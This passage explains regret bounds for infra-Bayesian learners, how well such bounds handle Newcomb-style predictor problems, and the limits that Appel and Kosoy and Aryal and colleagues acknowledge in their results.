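The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The best earlier bound for this setting grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average shrank only like $T^{-1/3}$. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate in $T$.

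Regret here is measured against the guaranteed reward because earlier work had shown that comparing the learner with the best policy in hindsight makes the unavoidable regret in some of these problems grow exponentially with episode length.

These bounds only partly cover predictors, because the hypotheses are sets of ordinary probability distributions, which cannot represent a contradicted forecast as missing probability. If the predictor foresees the actual action, a true hypothesis can guarantee 10 for one-boxing, and a low-regret learner that includes this hypothesis will earn about 10 a round. But a predictor that knows only the policy's probabilities may leave the box empty in a round where the learner happens to one-box. A hypothesis that covers every policy the learner might follow can then guarantee only 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so low regret ensures only 5 a round.

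*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* has a stronger result for repeated play against a perfect predictor of deterministic policies. An agent whose hypotheses include the model with missing probability can have low regret only if it converges to one-boxing. An ordinary value learner can't converge to one-boxing when the predictor reads its policy, because always one-boxing isn't ratifiable. The result gives a necessary condition for successful learning, but not a learning algorithm.

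Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does in the safe worlds of the trap bandit. They list neural networks, large sets of hypotheses and problems with several steps as future work.
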